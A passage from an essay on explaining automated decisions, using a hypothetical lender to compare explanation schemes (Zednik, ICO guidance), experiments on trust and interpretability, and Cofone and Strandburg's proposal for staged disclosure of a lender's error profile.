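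| Examiner | A regulator or lawyer | Why | Whether the system treats a foreign birthplace as a risk |
| Creator | The engineer | How, and sometimes where | Which categories the system has learned to sort people into |

Zednik uses "why" narrowly, to ask which pattern in the world the output follows. He retells a well-known story, probably untrue, about a neural network that learned to distinguish friendly tanks from enemy ones. It sorted the photographs correctly, but only because the friendly tanks stood in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud. Someone describing what the network did would say that it sorted the tanks correctly, but someone explaining why would mention the weather. Zednik concludes that most people around a system need to look at the world it was trained on, not inside the machine.

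The scheme does not cover the question of why the lender refuses everyone below 0.5, because the answer is a manager's decision and not a pattern in the data. Zednik is also inconsistent about examiners, giving them why-questions at first and adding how-questions in his conclusion. The second version is better supported, since the expert who examined New York's DNA program had to read its code to find the step that dropped evidence.

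His reason for not telling applicants how the system works is that they own their data but the company owns the process. This argument about ownership does not show that applicants would have no use for the information. Spain's Supreme Court gave little weight to a similar argument when it ordered the government to release BOSCO's code.

### The Information Commissioner's six types

*Explaining decisions made with AI* offers a more practical scheme. This guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, and The Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute for AI, advises organisations on how to explain decisions to the people they affect. It distinguishes six types of explanation, listed in ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* It also separates explanations of the process (how people designed and ran the system) from explanations of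 the outcome (what happened in one case). The lender could use the scheme like this.

| Type | About the process | About this refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | How the formula works and why the lender chose it | Which facts lowered the applicant's score |
| Responsibility | Who built the system and who runs it | Whom to ask for a human review |
| Data | Which past loans trained the formula | Which facts about the applicant the lender used, and where it got them |
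| Fairness | How the lender checked for bias | Whether it treated similar applicants alike |
| Safety and performance | How often the estimates prove accurate | How reliable they are for people like this applicant |
| Impact | How the lender monitors the effects of its refusals | What the refusal may mean for the applicant |

These types cover more than Zednik's questions do. Responsibility and impact explanations concern the organisation, and a good rationale explanation would include some of the lender's design choices.

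The guidance also affects which model an organisation should build. The ICO's *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information* advises that the standards for justifying loan decisions largely require fully transparent systems. A lender that uses location data from people's phones should record what the location is supposed to reveal about a borrower. A company that chooses a model people cannot read should record why and tell applicants that its explanation tools do not give a full picture.

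The law firm RPC's summary, *ICO publishes guidance on AI decision making*, lists five factors that should shape an explanation: the sector, the data, the impact of the decision, its urgency and the audience. But lenders don't have to follow the guidance, which ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining AI in practice* describes as good practice, not a statutory code. The ICO placed the guidance under review after a new data law passed in June 2025.

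### One wrong record and three people

Suppose the two missed payments in the refused applicant's file belong to someone else with the same name. Without them, the lender would have granted the loan. The mistake matters to the applicant, the bank's auditor and a regulator, but each has a different job to do.

| Person | What they must do | Type of explanation | What it would contain |
|---|---|---|---|
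| Refused applicant | Correct the file and get the loan | Data and rationale, about this refusal | The file shows two missed payments, and without them the lender would have agreed |
| Bank's auditor | Find the cause and any other cases | Data, safety and performance, about the process | How the software matches payment records to people, and a sample of its matches |
| Regulator | Decide whether the lender broke the law and what it must put right | Fairness and responsibility, about the process | How often wrong matches occur in each group, who knew and what they did |

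Only the auditor is likely to need source code, because programmers may have written the matching rule by hand. For example, the program might compare names and ignore dates of birth. The applicant could not fix that program, and the regulator can order the lender to fix it without reading the code. But if the regulator suspects that the auditor is hiding something, it may want the code too. What people need therefore depends on what they suspect and whom they trust, as well as on their role.

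The three explanations also depend on one another. The applicant is the only person who knows at a glance that the missed payments are not theirs. If the lender's letter mentioned only a low income, which is also accurate relative to the average applicant, the applicant would have no reason to complain, and the auditor might never learn that the matching software was faulty.

### Four ways an explanation might help

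Matching explanations to people is sensible in theory, but it assumes that people can use the explanations they get. An explanation of the refusal could help in at least four ways.

| Outcome | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Trust | The applicant believes that the lender decided fairly |
| Understanding | The applicant can predict how the lender would decide another case |
| Error detection | The applicant or an employee notices that the missed payments are someone else's |
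| Successful challenge | The lender corrects the file and grants the loan |

An explanation that achieves one of these outcomes may not achieve the others. An applicant may trust a wrong decision, or understand the formula perfectly and still overlook the false record. Experiments on the first three outcomes have produced considerably different results.

### Explanations and trust

In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), the public administration scholar Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen compared two kinds of transparency. Accessibility means that outsiders can access the algorithm, while explainability means that someone tells people how it reached its result. Publishing source code provides access but not necessarily an explanation.

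He tested both in two invented situations. In one, the government had turned down a visa application, a decision that leaves the official little room for personal judgement. In the other, the authorities suspected someone of welfare fraud, where the official has much more room. He expected transparency to increase trust in both, on the theory that people accept decisions more readily if the procedure seems fair.

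Explaining the algorithm affected trust more than making it accessible did. Part of the effect extended to trust in the official who made the decision. But the effects were inconsistent across the two situations, so an explanation that reassures visa applicants may not reassure people whom an agency suspects of fraud. Grimmelikhuijsen concludes that access alone is not enough to win citizens' trust.

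Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the research in *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"*. FORRT's entry in an online atlas of replications, *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, records the result as mixed. Explanations again increased trust, but this time access mattered too. The evidence that explaining helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that access does little.

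Neither result shows whether publishing code helps people find faults. When the defence's expert read the code of New York's DNA program, he gave people a reason to trust it less. A study of trust could count that as a failure of transparency, although it was one of the most useful things access to code has achieved.

A Dutch study of police technology raises a further doubt about trust as a measure. In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on recommendations that a police algorithm gives to the public. The second, with 1,005 participants, tested a "directive" explanation, which tells people exactly what to do to get the result they want. This is close to the counterfactual advice a lender might give an applicant.

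Explanations of every kind increased trust, including trust shown in people's behaviour. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that people may respond to the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. If they are right, a lender could gain trust with a polite letter that reveals almost nothing. Applicants could then trust even a wrong refusal, which would probably make them less likely to appeal.

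### Does seeing the formula help people catch mistakes?

The most detailed evidence on understanding and error detection comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). It reports four experiments with 3,800 people in the United States, recruited through a website for small paid tasks. The participants estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with help from a model.

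The model was a simple formula like the lender's. The shorter version used two facts, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and the longer version used eight. Some participants saw the formula with its numbers, while others saw only the result. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

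In the first experiment, each participant went through three steps for every apartment:

1. They looked at the apartment's details and guessed what the model would predict.
2. They saw the model's prediction.
3. They gave their own estimate of the price.

The gap between a participant's guess at the model's prediction and the actual prediction shows how well they understand the model. The gap between the prediction and their own estimate shows how closely they follow it. Following the model helps with ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than the participants, but not with an apartment that has one bedroom and three bathrooms, because the formula adds $700,000 for two extra bathrooms that few buyers would want.

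People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so in this sense seeing the formula helped them understand it. They also said they were slightly more confident in the model than people who saw only the results of the eight-fact model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they followed its predictions on ordinary apartments no more closely. Asking people how much they trust a system may therefore be a poor way to find out how they will use it.

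Most surprisingly, when the model overpriced the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see its formula stayed closer to its price than people who could not. The researchers suspected that New York's high prices had confused participants, so they repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, and got the same result.

### Why more information made it worse

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment. The guessing step may also have influenced them, because people who could see the formula guessed the model's inflated price more accurately and still had that guess in front of them when they gave their own estimate.

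The third experiment, with 1,000 people, changed the order. Participants estimated all the prices before they learned that there was a model, and could revise their estimates after seeing its predictions. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first says $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between people who saw the two-fact formula and people who saw only the eight-fact model's results. This time, people who could see the formula were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes. Perhaps they had already noticed the odd apartments while making their own estimates.

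In the last experiment, 800 people skipped the guessing step, and half of them saw a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who could see the formula did worse again than those who couldn't. With the warning, the two groups did about equally well, and both corrected the model more than people who had no warning.

These findings matter for a lender whose employees review the system's refusals. If the formula fills the screen, an employee may check the arithmetic and overlook that one of the missed payments dates from when the applicant was still at school. Asking employees for their own judgement before showing them the score, or warning them about unusual files, might help, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues present both as ideas for further testing.

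Readable models can still help people find faults. The researchers chose their strange apartments by reading the formula, where they could see immediately that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. The same formula distracted people who were working through cases, which is good evidence for matching explanations to tasks. An auditor who wants to know where a model will fail should see its weights, but an employee handling fifty files a day may do better without them.

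The participants were members of the public who were paid a few dollars to estimate apartment prices, and all of them worked with versions of one formula. Loan officers know their subject and may be harder to distract. The experiments also tested people who use a model, not people it is used to assess. A refused loan applicant has only one file to look at and knows it better than anyone.

### People with experience

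Other experiments come closer to the work of officials. In *Will Algorithms Blind People?* (2020), participants made government decisions without an algorithm, with hand-written rules or with machine learning. The algorithms' suggestions were sometimes wrong. Algorithms led to more correct decisions overall, and explanations helped people with experience detect wrong suggestions. Even experienced participants missed some mistakes, so being able to trace how a system reached its suggestion did not guarantee a correct decision.

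This is more encouraging than the apartment experiments, and experience may explain the difference. Someone who has handled many similar cases knows what a normal one looks like and can use an explanation to check it, whereas a newcomer has to learn what is normal while reading the explanation.

*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) found that police officers followed AI recommendations that agreed with what they already thought, rather than trusting the system blindly. This habit can lead officers to reject bad recommendations, but it can also lead prejudiced officers to reject fair ones, so Selten and colleagues doubt that fair AI systems will correct human bias. The finding also suggests that a lender can't assume its staff will catch errors just because they are willing to overrule the system. They may overrule it mainly when it surprises them, and a false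 record of missed payments would not surprise an employee who already thought the applicant looked unreliable.

### Successful challenge

None of these experiments measured whether an explanation helped someone overturn a wrong decision, although this is the outcome that matters most to a refused applicant. To measure it, researchers would need to include both refusals they know are wrong and refusals they know are right. If an explanation made everyone appeal, more mistakes would be overturned, but people with no case would waste their time. A good explanation would increase appeals mostly among people the lender had wrongly refused.

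In court cases, disabled people in Arkansas and defendants in New York exposed errors, but they had help from lawyers, expert witnesses and the courts. Their success does not show what a refused borrower could achieve alone with a one-page letter.

de Bruijn, Warnier and Janssen (2022), in *The perils and pitfalls of explainable AI*, doubt that most people could achieve much. They think most members of the public lack the expertise to judge from an explanation whether a decision was fair. Simplifying the explanation makes it easier to follow but less accurate, and the experts who simplify it make choices that other experts could dispute.

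This is a stronger objection to explaining a whole model than to explaining one decision. An applicant needs no expertise to recognise that a missed payment is not theirs, but they would need data on other borrowers, and someone to analyse that data, to find out whether the weight of −0.8 is too high. Zednik accepts that it may be possible to explain some systems only to specialists, and suggests that society could then protect people's rights through arrangements such as expert witnesses.

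### Who decides what others may know?

If different people should get different explanations, someone has to decide who gets which. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) propose giving developers tools that trace a model's internal computations, and giving customers and patients simpler accounts of how a different input would have changed the result. They also warn that explaining is never neutral, because it involves decisions about who gets to understand a system and whose knowledge counts.

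At present the organisation usually makes these decisions. Under the ICO's guidance, for example, the lender selects the types of explanation it considers relevant. A lender with a weak case on fairness could decide that applicants mainly want to know about data. The experiments on trust make this more worrying, because if almost any explanation increases trust, an organisation can choose the one that reveals least and still gain trust.

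The Dutch government's SyRI system combined personal data from many public databases to look for possible fraud, and it marked whole neighbourhoods as suspicious. The government refused to publish the model, arguing that people would adapt their behaviour to it. Residents of those neighbourhoods had no say in that decision. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the use of SyRI, partly because outsiders could not check how it worked.

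Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, answer this objection without giving up the idea of different explanations for different people. The two law professors, at Oxford and New York University, treat anyone who makes important decisions about people as an agent of the public. Agents sometimes serve themselves, as when an employee avoids work that the boss cannot see. A lender that pleads trade secrets may be protecting an invention or hiding a careless design, and outsiders can't tell which. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that the law should decide what to disclose, because the lender has an interest in the answer. They propose disclosure in stages:

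1. The lender publishes its error profile: how often it refuses people who would repay and accepts people who would not, overall and for each important group. It also publishes statistics on how well its data represent the population. Cofone and Strandburg think none of this could help cheats or competitors.
2. If one kind of error is much more common than the other, or one group suffers more errors, the lender must justify the difference.
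3. If the justification fails, the lender must disclose more, such as the facts it uses, their weights and the sources of its data. The public receives the parts that nobody can exploit, and an oversight body receives the rest, which may include the code.

Suppose the formula would have refused 10% of reliable borrowers in one district (80 of 800) and 30% in another (240 of 800). The lender would have to explain why reliable borrowers in the second district are three times as likely to be turned away. It might find it easier to explain why it wrongly refuses more people than it wrongly accepts, since a default costs it more than a repaid loan earns.

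### How much secrecy is left

Cofone and Strandburg also narrow the argument that applicants will cheat if they know the rules. They do not count earning more or paying bills on time to qualify for a loan as cheating. Nobody can exploit a fact they cannot change, and if a rule predicts badly, publishing it does little harm.

The difficult cases are rules that work only while they are secret, such as one that favours well-dressed applicants. Cofone and Strandburg would first ask why the lender cannot find an equally accurate rule that it could publish. If there is none, they accept that the secret rule may be the best available, and would let an oversight body examine it but keep it from applicants.

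Their proposal only partly answers the objection. It moves control over information from the lender to legislators and regulators, who can also withhold it from the public. A regulator is better placed to decide than the company under suspicion, but when a welfare office uses the system, the office and its regulator belong to the same state. Applicants would be safer if the law treated a tailored explanation as a minimum and let them ask for more.

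The first stage is also difficult because a lender has no repayment records for the people it refused, so it can only estimate how many would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg reply that developers are best placed to make this estimate and should use the best methods available, even if the result is approximate.

An error profile can also measure the wrong thing, as they acknowledge. A profile based on cost would have shown no problem with the American health-care tool, and the later stages would have begun only if someone had already asked whether the tool should predict cost.
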